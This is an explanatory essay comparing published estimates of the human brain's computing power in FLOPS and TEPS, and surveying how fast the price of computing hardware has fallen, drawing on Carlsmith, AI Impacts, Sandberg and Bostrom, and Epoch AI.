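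Researchers have run models with as many neurons as a human brain. According to *CerebroSim* (2026), one such model had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 graphics chips. The paper presents its own simulator, for the LineShine supercomputer, with about twice as many synapses. More detailed models are much smaller. The paper gives the example of a mouse cortex model with 9 million neurons, which used 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer.

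These runs show that computers can handle a network of human size, but not which level of detail is enough. Finding that out would require a comparison with a real brain, and the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre. Adjusting a model until it matches a brain also takes far more computing than running it once. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes large spiking models as poorly suited to repeated runs with different settings, or to fitting one particular person. Zanichelli and colleagues do not include the computing needed for fitting in their estimates. They also omit long-term changes in the synapses, so neither of their emulated brains could form new memories.

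### Communication between neurons

If moving data is the bottleneck, FLOPS may be the wrong unit for comparing computers with brains. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) instead measured the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS).

TEPS comes from a supercomputer benchmark. The computer builds a large random graph, a set of points joined by links called edges. It then searches outward from a starting point, following edges to every point it can reach. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second. The search involves little arithmetic, so the score mostly depends on how fast the machine can fetch data from memory and pass it between processors.

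AI Impacts suspects that communication limits brains as well. As a computer gets larger, its connections have to grow in number faster than its processors to keep data moving quickly between them, and the brain is a large computer. AI Impacts estimates that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy on communication, and the brain would probably have evolved to use that energy elsewhere if communication mattered little. Communication is also easier to count than computation, because a spike crossing a synapse is a definite event, while nobody knows what one operation in a brain is.

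The calculation treats neurons as points and synapses as edges:

1. The brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses.
2. A neuron fires 0.1 to 2 times per second on average.
3. The brain therefore performs between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

Hall and others used the same multiplication to count synaptic events, but with a much higher firing rate of 100 per second. Grace used the firing rate of neurons because researchers had found it too hard to measure how often synapses carry spikes. If the neurons that fire most also have the most synapses, the true figure is higher. The best computer on the benchmark at the time, the American supercomputer Sequoia, reached 0.23 × 10^14 TEPS. The estimate for the brain therefore ranged from about the same as Sequoia's score to about thirty times higher.

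A point in the benchmark's graphs has 32 edges on average, while a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, because the time a search takes depends mainly on the total number of edges. Random graphs are also particularly hard to search, so a brain whose connections are mostly local should be easier. A spike may carry more information than the benchmark sends along an edge, since its exact timing can matter. But doubling the number of moments at which a neuron can fire adds only one bit to each signal.

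AI Impacts (2015) also converted its TEPS estimate into FLOPS, using the ratio between the two measures in existing computers (about 500 floating-point operations per edge), and got 0.9 × 10^16 to 33.7 × 10^16. That ratio reflects how engineers build supercomputers, and AI Impacts has not investigated whether it holds for brains, so the TEPS range is more reliable than the FLOPS range.

### Storage

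A computer that matches the brain must also store as much information as the brain. AI Impacts estimates the brain's storage at 10 to 100 terabytes. Moravec's figure of one byte per synapse is at the top of that range.

An emulation needs much more storage, because it has to record which neurons each synapse joins. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8 bytes for each of 10^15 connections, which makes 8,000 terabytes for a spiking network. They also list a far lower estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who concluded in 1986 from memory experiments that people learn about 2 bits per second while awake. Over a lifetime this comes to 1.5 × 10^9 bits, or less than 200 megabytes. Landauer was estimating what people can later show they remember, while the terabyte figures describe the capacity of the synapses, much of which may go to skills, habits or spare copies.

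### Carlsmith's four methods

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith examined all these approaches for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than 30 experts and sorted the estimates into four groups by method.

| Method | Procedure | Range in FLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform its tasks | 10^13 to 10^17 |
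| Functional | Scale up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do | 10^12 to 10^14, from the retina |
| Limit | Divide the brain's power supply by the least energy that erasing a bit can take | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Measure how fast the brain moves information | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The mechanistic range is Carlsmith's own. The functional range comes from Moravec's and Merkle's work on the retina, and AI Impacts converted the communication range from TEPS.

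Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method. He takes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses that each carry 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. He allows 1 to 100 floating-point operations for each spike through a synapse. He finds the arguments for a lower figure stronger than those for a higher one.

He trusts the functional method less, partly because he shares the doubts about whether the retina is typical. He takes estimates based on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images, as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low. He discusses the communication method only briefly and has not vetted its estimates.

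The limit method relies on the physicist Rolf Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on the temperature. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every floating-point operation in an equivalent computer corresponds to at least one erased bit in the brain, the computer needs no more than 7 × 10^21 FLOPS. Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed such a bound, although he does not consider the method conclusive.

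That argument is conditional, so Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for electrophysiology and the metabolome, 10^22 and 10^25, can be right even though both are above the limit. A computer has to calculate step by step what the ions in a neuron do by themselves, so simulating the brain's chemistry exactly may take more arithmetic operations than the number of bits the brain has the energy to erase. The limit is more relevant to a program that does the brain's work efficiently.

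An energy-based estimate is much lower if it starts from nerve signals instead of the physical minimum. Merkle, in work that Sandberg and Bostrom list, considered the energy used at the nodes of Ranvier, gaps in a nerve fibre's insulation where the signal regains its strength. He estimated 2 × 10^15 operations per second, less than a millionth of the Landauer limit.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOPS is needed. These probabilities are his personal judgments. He is not a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

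He also noticed that much depends on where an expert starts. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that a simplification loses nothing. Both kinds of evidence are hard to get. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of brain research to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and change every part of it, they found interesting structure but could not explain how the chip processed information. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but in 2020 nobody had a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues reported that models reproduce specific behaviours of the worm, which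 is progress but still far from showing which details a model of the human brain could leave out.

### From one gaming card to millions

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that 10^14 FLOPS is a very conservative upper bound for running an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed that people had already spent a few years making the program more efficient, and he excluded the computing power needed to train it. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming graphics card is rated at about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOPS, so a single card might be enough.

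Byrnes started from Carlsmith's count of spikes and chose low values. He assumed 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second and one operation for each, which gives at most 10^14 operations per second. He allowed only one operation because he thinks much of what synapses do is simple logic, such as checking whether several signals have arrived together. He then expected to reduce the total by roughly another factor of 100, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithms could write them directly for a computer instead of simulating neurons. He acknowledged that he did not justify the size of this factor.

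He later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to get its games to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times as fast. Less exact imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, so exactness can require far more computing power. But the people who wrote the less exact versions knew what the console was supposed to do. Programmers knew this about the retina too, but not about most of the cortex.

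Critics objected that a graphics card reaches its rated speed only on dense arithmetic, which multiplies large tables of numbers and uses every entry. In the cortex, two nearby neurons are usually not connected, and few neurons fire at any moment. A program that uses dense arithmetic has to fill in the missing connections with zeros. This turns 10^14 synapses into at least 10^15 entries, and updating them 100 times per second takes 10^17 FLOPS. A program that skips the zeros is limited by how fast the card can read memory. If each operation needs about one byte from memory, 10^14 operations per second require 10^14 bytes per second. The card can read only 10^12, so the model would need about a hundred cards.

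Byrnes replied that a program doesn't need to store a number for every synapse. He estimates, partly by comparing people's general knowledge with the size of language models, that an adult brain holds no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. The card could read that much 100 times per second. His critics answered that compressed knowledge usually takes more work to use, because a program must search more of it for each answer. They are right that the card's rated speed overstates what it can do with a brain-like network, but this does not show that human-level AI needs 10^17 FLOPS, because that figure assumes a program that copies the synapses one by one.

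Learning may raise the requirement too. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thinks each synapse needs about 1,000 operations per second, or 10^17 for the whole brain, because the processes by which neurons change with experience are complicated. Byrnes allows about one operation per second for each synapse. Dalrymple said his figure would be a lot lower for a brain that only used what it already knew.

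Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS. They ask whether AI could do most human work for less than $25 an hour, and they treat the brain as the best available guide to how much computing that would take. They argue that AI might need much less than the brain because its designers face fewer constraints than evolution did, or much more because early versions of a technology are usually inefficient and chips that multiply matrices have constraints of their own. They give an 80% probability that the requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, or roughly 10^16 to 10^25 FLOPS. Byrnes's 10^14 and Carlsmith's 10^15 are both below this range.

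Reaching 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS would take between 1 million and 12 million RTX 4090 cards at their rated speed. By Carlsmith's count of spikes, this range implies at least 100,000 operations for each spike that crosses a synapse, while he allows at most 100. The range makes sense if the voltages and ion channels inside neurons do a great deal of computing, and it is close to the corrected total for electrophysiology. If each operation erased one bit, the brain would use 7 to 70 times the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit, but Merkle's estimate suggests that nerve signals use millions of times the minimum.

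Byrnes could still be right about AI if the brain performs 10^20 operations per second, but only if a program could do the brain's work with a millionth of the operations. He expects better programming to reduce the number of operations only about a hundredfold.

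## Why the estimates differ by five orders of magnitude or more

The gap depends on whose figures you include. Hall's scale runs from 11 for Minsky to 16 for Kurzweil, a difference of five orders of magnitude. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) gives a range of 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOPS, more than eleven orders of magnitude. The top of that range matches Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for an emulation that tracks the chemicals inside neurons. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015) lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28, but AI Impacts had not reviewed them and thought some did not look credible.

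### The status of the Minsky figure

Hall's figure for Minsky is based on a top-end PC of 2007, not on an estimate of the brain. In the Foresight Institute post, Hall reports only that Minsky kept insisting that existing processing power was adequate for AI, and chooses the PC "to keep things simple". Minsky may have had other machines in mind. If he meant the fastest computers of the day, his level would be higher than Moravec's, because Hall rates a $30 million IBM supercomputer at more than 14 in the same passage.

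The rating also depends on when the remark was made. At Hall's rate of 2.5 points per decade, the same remark made in 1997 would have produced a rating of 8.5, less than Moravec's figure for the retina alone. Saying that existing machines are enough also sets only an upper limit on the computing power needed, since much slower machines might also be enough.

Without Minsky's estimate, the gap on Hall's scale is 2.5 orders of magnitude, and it shrinks to half an order with Kurzweil's more recent figure of 10^14. Hall's *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* did not mention Minsky and gave a range of 10 to 10,000 teraops, a gap of three orders.

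### Changing one factor at a time

Most of the other differences come from a few choices. Suppose that the brain has 10^14 synapses, that each carries one signal per second, and that a computer needs one operation to reproduce a signal. The computer then needs 10^14 operations per second to reproduce the brain's signals. The table shows how much other choices change this figure.

| Choice | Starting value | Alternatives | Shift in orders of magnitude |
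|---|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | +1 |
| Average firing rate | 1 per second | 0.1 to 100 | −1 to +2 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 100 to 1,000 | +2 to +3 |
| Biological detail | Signals between neurons | Ion channels, or chemistry as well | +8 to +11 |
| Better algorithms | None | Simpler programs that replace groups of neurons | −2 to −3 |
| Numerical precision | 32 bits | 8 to 138 bits | −0.6 to +0.6 |
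| Delivered speed | Chips run at their rated speed | Memory holds the chips back | +2 to +3.5 |

Kurzweil's estimate for a detailed simulation, for example, uses the same 10^14 connections. He assumes 100 signals per second (+2) and 1,000 calculations per signal (+3), which gives 10^19 calculations per second. But the shifts can't always be added together, because the choices overlap. A program that models ion channels has to update them thousands of times per second whether or not the neuron fires, so the firing rate no longer affects the estimate.

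The firing rate is the factor with the best evidence. Every pulse uses energy, so the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who put the average in the cortex at 0.16 pulses per second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Electrodes often record higher rates, but they tend to pick up the most active cells. In the part of a cat's brain that first processes images, more than 90% of the neurons may be almost silent.

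An average of 100 firings per second is therefore much too high as a description of the brain, though it may be a sensible update rate for a simulation. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes 1,000 to 2,000 firings per second, the most that a neuron's recovery time allows. With 1,000 to 10,000 operations per firing, its total for the brain is 86 petaflops to 1.72 exaflops. Using a maximum makes some sense, because a computer's rated speed is also a maximum. But at one firing per second, the same formula gives about 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second, roughly three orders of magnitude less.

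The number of operations per signal is harder to estimate. One is enough if a signal only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, because the computer just adds a number. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 more operations to reproduce how the effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 for learning. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 more than covers these. Nobody knows which learning rule the brain follows, but most of the rules researchers have tried need little computation. One that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons takes perhaps 3 to 5 operations per update, and the standard method for training AI systems roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network.

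Kurzweil's 1,000 calculations are meant to cover the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals. Signals on the same branch can affect one another before they reach the cell body. Carlsmith explains why modelling this may add little computation. Adding up a neuron's 1,000 inputs and then calculating whether it fires takes about 1,010 operations. If the model first adds up 100 inputs on each of ten branches and calculates an output for each branch, the total is 1,120. A branching tree cannot have more of these output calculations than it has inputs, so the total rises at most about elevenfold. The argument fails, however, if the program has to recalculate every branch each millisecond but handles a synapse only when a signal arrives. A hundred branches per neuron could then raise the total a hundredfold.

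Biological detail makes the largest difference. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), whose work Carlsmith discusses, trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about 2 × 10^10 FLOPS for the one cell, or 2 × 10^21 FLOPS for 10^11 neurons. When they removed the effects of a single type of receptor from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough. This is evidence that neurons are complicated, but the network copied a simulation, not a living cell, and it had to predict every pulse and the voltage very precisely. The researchers expected that a smaller network might be enough.

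Better algorithms lower the estimate, and computer chips give some idea of how much. The V100, an Nvidia chip for data centres, has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per cycle, or 2 × 10^19 operations per second. It actually performs about 10^14, so the count is 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses may overestimate the brain's computation in a similar way. But Carlsmith warns that brain parts do not correspond neatly to chip parts, and that counting parts without understanding the system can also give too low a figure.

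Numerical precision matters much less. Carlsmith cites a measurement of at least 4.7 bits of information per synapse, or about 26 distinguishable strengths, and guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. The 2025 neuromorphic paper assumes 34 to 138 bits, which is at most about 17 times as many.

The factor in the last row of the table changes how much hardware someone has to buy, even if the assumptions about the brain stay the same. Carlsmith's figures assume that a computer has enough memory, and fast enough connections, to run at full speed. One V100 reaches the starting figure of 10^14 operations per second, but it would take more than 3,000 of them to store one byte for each of 10^14 synapses. In a large brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, the synapse strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated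 the network's connections at every time step.

### Different questions about the same brain

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Lennie and Bostrom cannot both be right about how often neurons fire. Others arise because the authors are answering different questions:

- What is the least hardware that could do everything a person can do, by any method? Minsky's remark is about this question, and Moravec's estimate comes close to it.
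- How much hardware does software need if it works roughly as the brain does? Most synapse counts address this.
- How much hardware does it take to copy a particular brain? Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of emulation answer this one.

A working copy of a brain would also be brain-like software, and brain-like software that worked well enough could do human tasks. The computing power required should therefore increase down the list, so an estimate of 10^14 for human tasks is compatible with one of 10^22 for a copy.

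Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between imitating a person and emulating one with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. A faithful emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. This stricter requirement alone may mean that an emulation needs more computing power.

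The retina shows how much the question matters. Moravec's figure of 10^9 instructions per second is for detecting edges and motion. Two research groups have since trained neural networks to predict the pulses that the retina's output cells send to the brain. Carlsmith roughly calculates that running such networks for a whole human retina would take 10^13 or 10^14 FLOPS, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. That gap is about as wide as the one between Minsky's and Kurzweil's estimates.

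Part of this gap is factual. Moravec's edge and motion programs leave out the retina's ability to anticipate where a moving object will be, adapt to changes in brightness and suppress vision while the eyes jump between points. The networks may also be larger than necessary. But a robot builder does not need to know when each cell fires, and could reasonably stop at a program that lets the robot see well enough.

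### Why no single number is equivalent to the brain

Carlsmith expected to find an accepted meaning for the brain's speed in FLOPS, but concluded that there probably isn't one. He tried several ways of making the idea precise, and each either fails to give a single number or depends on something we can't learn by studying the brain.

The simplest definition is the fewest operations that would let a computer match human performance by any method. This minimum may have a definite value, but it depends on the best algorithms that could ever exist, and the brain is only one example of how to do the tasks. The computer scientist Paul Christiano expects that the brain does at least some tasks about as efficiently as possible. If he is right, the brain is a better guide to the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate whether he is.

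Even if the program must work as the brain does, the estimate depends on how closely it must do so. A program could divide its work between two halves, as the brain does, and do everything else differently. Carlsmith's example is the game Donkey Kong running on a 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s. To play the game the way the 6502 does, a program could copy the processor's transistors, its logic gates or the circuits that add numbers. All of these are correct descriptions of the same chip, but simulating it at each level takes a very different amount of computing power. One simulation of the transistors ran at a thousandth of the chip's speed on a computer with a clock a thousand times as fast.

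Forecasters could instead estimate how much computing power the first human-level AI will use. That estimate would be the most useful to them, but it depends on what engineers manage to build. Counting the brain's operations directly does not work either, because the brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it sends signals through synapses, and the total depends on which of these events count as operations.

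Carlsmith finds it promising to define a machine's computing power as the FLOPS required by the most demanding task that a programmer of unlimited skill could make it do. This definition gives the real speed of a V100 chip, but it is unclear what would count as programming a brain. Teaching a person presumably would count, while rearranging the synapses by hand might turn the brain into a different machine.

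Some writers now treat the number as a convention. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOPS as one "brain-equivalent", a reference unit and "not a literal claim" that this much computing would reproduce a mind. It gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17, depending on which neural events count as operations, and treats the width of the range as a measure of how much is still unknown about cognition. This is only partly right, because if the range comes from a choice about what to count, some of it would remain even if cognition were fully understood.

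### What neuroscience could settle

Better measurements could narrow the estimates of the firing rate, the number of synapses and the number of strengths a synapse can have, and could show how much computing dendrites do. As a direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a single cortical neuron to recognise handwritten digits, which a network of the size they used can do. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates, but Christiano is very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

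Zanichelli and colleagues call the level of detail needed to copy a brain "a strictly empirical question". They propose to collect data on structure, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which details a faithful model of such a small brain requires. Researchers can record about a hundred times as much neural activity as they could in 2008, but nobody has yet recorded every pulse from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. If their proposed work succeeds, it could remove most of the seven orders of magnitude between the estimates for a model of firing neurons and those for a model of their chemistry.

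A group of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and related animals produces a rhythm that drives the stomach muscles. Simple models reproduce this rhythm well, and models with very different synapse strengths produce almost the same rhythm, so a program that only has to reproduce it can ignore the exact values. But the neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith that the cells' chemistry also helps the animal switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models cannot do. More data about the neurons will not settle whether the simple model is good enough, because that depends on what someone wants it to do.

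Even with perfect knowledge of the brain, we would still need computer science to determine how far a clever programmer could improve on it. Engineers know every transistor in the 6502 processor but can still disagree about how much computing power a program needs to replace it.

### The case for and against pooling

A forecaster who needs a single number or probability distribution might combine all the estimates. The main argument for this is that the methods have different weaknesses. Someone who distrusts synapse counts can look at AI programs instead, as the engineer Eric Drexler did in 2019. A speech recognition program that came close to human accuracy needed about 10^9 FLOPS. If the same job takes at least 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain is equivalent to no more than 10^12 FLOPS. A similar comparison with translation software gave 10^13, and Drexler concluded from several such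 cases that 10^15 is more than enough to match the brain. These figures do not depend on firing rates, so they give some support to the lower estimates based on synapse counts, which are not far from them.

These estimates depend on a guess about how much of the brain a task uses. Carlsmith, who made similar estimates from vision programs, compares making that guess to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?"

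Many of the estimates are also less independent than they look. Carlsmith lists nine, published between 1989 and 2017, that range from about 10^12 to 10^17. All nine multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate and differ mainly in the values they use, so if the method is wrong, all of them are wrong. Later papers also reuse earlier estimates. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15, so a forecaster who included both would count the same estimate twice.

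A more serious objection is that the estimates answer different questions, so their average may not answer any of them. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of AI Impacts' range is about 10^19, which is a hundred times the top of the range Carlsmith finds plausible for performing human tasks and about a thousandth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for an emulation with ion channels.

It makes more sense to pool only estimates of the same quantity, after correcting their known errors. With a firing rate of 1 per second, Hall's synapse-based estimate falls from 10^17 to 10^15, and Bostrom's falls to 5 × 10^14 if his factor of 5 bits is also removed. Both are then within an order of magnitude of Moravec's 10^14 and no higher than Carlsmith's 10^15. But Hall and Bostrom both assume one operation per signal. If reproducing a signal takes 100,000 operations, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate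 implies, both corrected estimates are too low by that factor, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

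## How fast computing has become cheaper

Published estimates of how fast computing gets cheaper differ almost fivefold. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows tenfold in a little over three years at the fastest estimated rate and in sixteen years at the slowest. Closing the gap between Minsky's and Kurzweil's levels would take about 17 years at the fastest rate and 80 at the slowest.

### How researchers build a price series

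Each point in a price-performance series combines a machine's speed with its price at a certain date, and researchers measure both in several ways. Moravec counted MIPS per $1,000. The economist William Nordhaus counted a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications in his 2001 study, one of several that AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted MIPS as well as FLOPS on LINPACK, a benchmark program that solves systems of equations.

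Benchmarks change over time. When AI Impacts tried to measure the recent trend in 2017, it twice found that supposedly the same benchmark gave substantially different results at different dates. For many chips, the only figure available is the theoretical peak speed, which comes from the specifications rather than a test. *Current FLOPS prices* (AI Impacts, 2015) puts the actual price of computing power on graphics cards at up to ten times what their peak speeds suggest. If peak figures overstate speed by the same factor every year, they still give the right rate of improvement despite getting the price level wrong.

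The price may be the launch price, a later retail price or an hourly rental rate, and it may cover only the chip or a working machine. AI Impacts compared a $30,000 server with the four processors inside it, which cost $22,000. It estimated that three years of electricity would add about 13% to the cost of the hardware. Most series correct for inflation. For example, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) gives prices in 2024 dollars. It counts only 32-bit operations.

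Errors matter less in a long series. AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* points out that each figure could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without hiding a trend that covers ten or fifteen orders of magnitude. Over a few years, the same errors could hide all the progress. AI Impacts' estimate for graphics cards fell from about $3 per billion FLOPS in 2015 to between 3 and 30 cents in 2017. AI Impacts attributed the difference to error and noise because it did not believe prices had fallen so far. It also warned that researchers look for mistakes when a result seems unbelievable, so the mistakes that remain probably favour believable results.

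### Moore's law and the price of computation

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on the most cost-effective chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, although Hall and many others use the name for the falling price of computation.

The price of computing falls faster than transistor counts rise if chips also run at higher clock speeds or if competition forces prices down. It falls more slowly if denser chips cost more to make or if the manufacturer takes a larger profit. The price trend is also older than the transistor, since Moravec's chart begins with mechanical calculators. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, converts the two-year doubling in Moore's law into a tenfold gain every 6.6 years to compare it with measured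 prices.

### The main series

| Source | Period | What it measures | Years per tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1900–1940 | MIPS per $1,000 | 13 |
| Moravec | 1940–1980 | MIPS per $1,000 | 6.7 |
| Moravec | Late 1990s | MIPS per $1,000 | 3.3 |
| Nordhaus | 1940–2001 | Standard operations per dollar | 5.3 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 1940s–2008 | MIPS per dollar | 5.6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 1940s–2008 | FLOPS per dollar | 7.7 |
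| Hall | Stated in 2007 | Speed at a constant price | 4 |
| AI Impacts | About 1990–2015 | MIPS or FLOPS per dollar | 4 |
| AI Impacts | To 2017 | Cheapest graphics cards, 32-bit | 10–16 |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 470 graphics cards, 32-bit | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | AI chips, weighted by spending | 5.8 |

The older series agree partly because they share data. Nordhaus took many of his figures from Moravec. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber indirectly did the same when they extended the record to 2014, and they also found a tenfold gain about every five years since 1940. Sandberg and Bostrom used a different collection of processor prices, so their figure of 5.6 years is better confirmation. Estimates for the years before 1940 disagree. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data show a tenfold gain in about 20 years, while Nordhaus found that performance per dollar fell.

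The rate also varied between decades. Nordhaus measured growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, so a tenfold gain took at least nine years. From 1980 to 2001, growth was about 80% a year, and a tenfold gain took about four years. Hall's rule of 2.5 orders of magnitude per decade matches this later period. AI Impacts' four-year figure does too, since every estimate it found for the years after 1990 was between 3.5 and 4 years. One of these estimates came from a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts called dubious, because the table's price for 2015 was less than a tenth of any price AI Impacts could find.

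AI Impacts based its much slower 2017 rate on two sets of graphics card data. The first set, peak speeds and launch prices mostly from Wikipedia, showed performance per dollar rising at a rate between about threefold in eight years and tenfold in ten. The second set came from old copies of a web page where the benchmark company Passmark ranked the 50 best-value cards. AI Impacts tracked a position near the top of that ranking, ignoring the very best cards because their scores were erratic, and found a tenfold gain every 12 years.

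Epoch AI's newest series tracks the performance per dollar of AI chips by dividing the combined peak speed of all the chips sold each quarter by the total spent on them, in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, which corresponds to a tenfold gain every 4.5 to 7.5 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest maker. Comparing the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, or a tenfold gain in nearly seven years.

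A comparison over a longer period gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation as its P100 did in 2016, but is about 200 times as fast. Computing power per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, or tenfold every 5.7 years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives 49% a year. The underlying data stop at the end of 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete, so the figure does not reflect price changes in 2026.

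### Why the rates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from which cards the researchers chose. Epoch AI got 8.2 years by fitting a line through all 470 cards in its dataset. It got 9.8 years, close to AI Impacts' range for the cheapest hardware, when it kept only the card with the most FLOPS per dollar in each month. It got 6.9 years for 26 cards that researchers had used in well-known AI projects. Epoch AI suspects that the 6.9-year figure partly reflects laboratories spending more on top cards over time, and it considers the figure for all cards more reliable.

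Gaming cards and data-centre chips also have very different prices. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) lists the RTX 4090 gaming card at $1,600 and the H100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2023, at about $30,600. A commenter on the essay notes that the gaming card is faster at general 32-bit arithmetic, at 82 teraflops against at most 67 for the H100, so it gives over 20 times as much of this arithmetic per dollar. On 8-bit matrix arithmetic, which AI programs use heavily, it gives about six times as much per dollar. A data-centre buyer also pays for larger memory and faster connections between chips, which FLOPS figures don't measure.

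Performance per dollar has also improved at different rates for gaming cards and data-centre chips. The RTX 5090 of 2025 provides less than 2% more 32-bit FLOPS per dollar than the RTX 4090 did, at launch prices not adjusted for inflation. Over roughly the same years, performance per dollar more than doubled between the H100 and the GB300, by Epoch AI's measure. Estimates of recent progress could therefore range from stagnation to rapid improvement, depending on which chips they track.

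Much of the progress in AI chips came from doing less precise arithmetic. Using 8 bits for each number instead of 32 lets a chip move and multiply more numbers at once, and recent chips have special circuits for multiplying tables of low-precision numbers. A 2019 analysis by Bergal, which Epoch AI cites, found that performance per dollar rose tenfold in 14.7 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit and 6.1 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in one step. Epoch AI objects that the analysis covered only nine record-setting graphics cards. In Epoch AI's own data, 16-bit arithmetic improved only slightly faster than 32-bit, and the difference was not statistically significant.

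Epoch AI's AI-chip series adjusts for precision by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. For programs that work just as well with shorter numbers, the price of computing has therefore fallen faster than the series shows. This gain cannot continue for long, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes only three halvings, which give an eightfold speedup if speed doubles each time.

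AI chips can be poor value for a scientist who needs 64-bit numbers. The Chip Letter's *GPU Compute* calculates that matching the 64-bit speed of Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, would take 46,000 H100s costing $1.38 billion. But Frontier could not match those H100s at machine learning.

Transistor improvements no longer produce all the gains they used to. According to AI Impacts, growth in processor clock speeds and the traditional Moore's law have reportedly slowed or stopped. Chips have still become faster, which Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* attributes to more transistors, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. Doubling every 2.3 years makes chips ten times faster every 7.6 years, not counting the further gains from number formats with fewer bits and specialised circuits.

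High profit margins can keep buyers from benefiting when chips become cheaper to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that Nvidia keeps about 80% of the price of its B200, another Blackwell chip, as gross margin, which implies a price of about $32,000. Memory costs Nvidia $2,900 per chip and packaging $1,100. The logic die, which does the calculating, makes up less than 15% of the production cost and less than 3% of the price, so halving the cost of its transistors would barely change what a customer pays.

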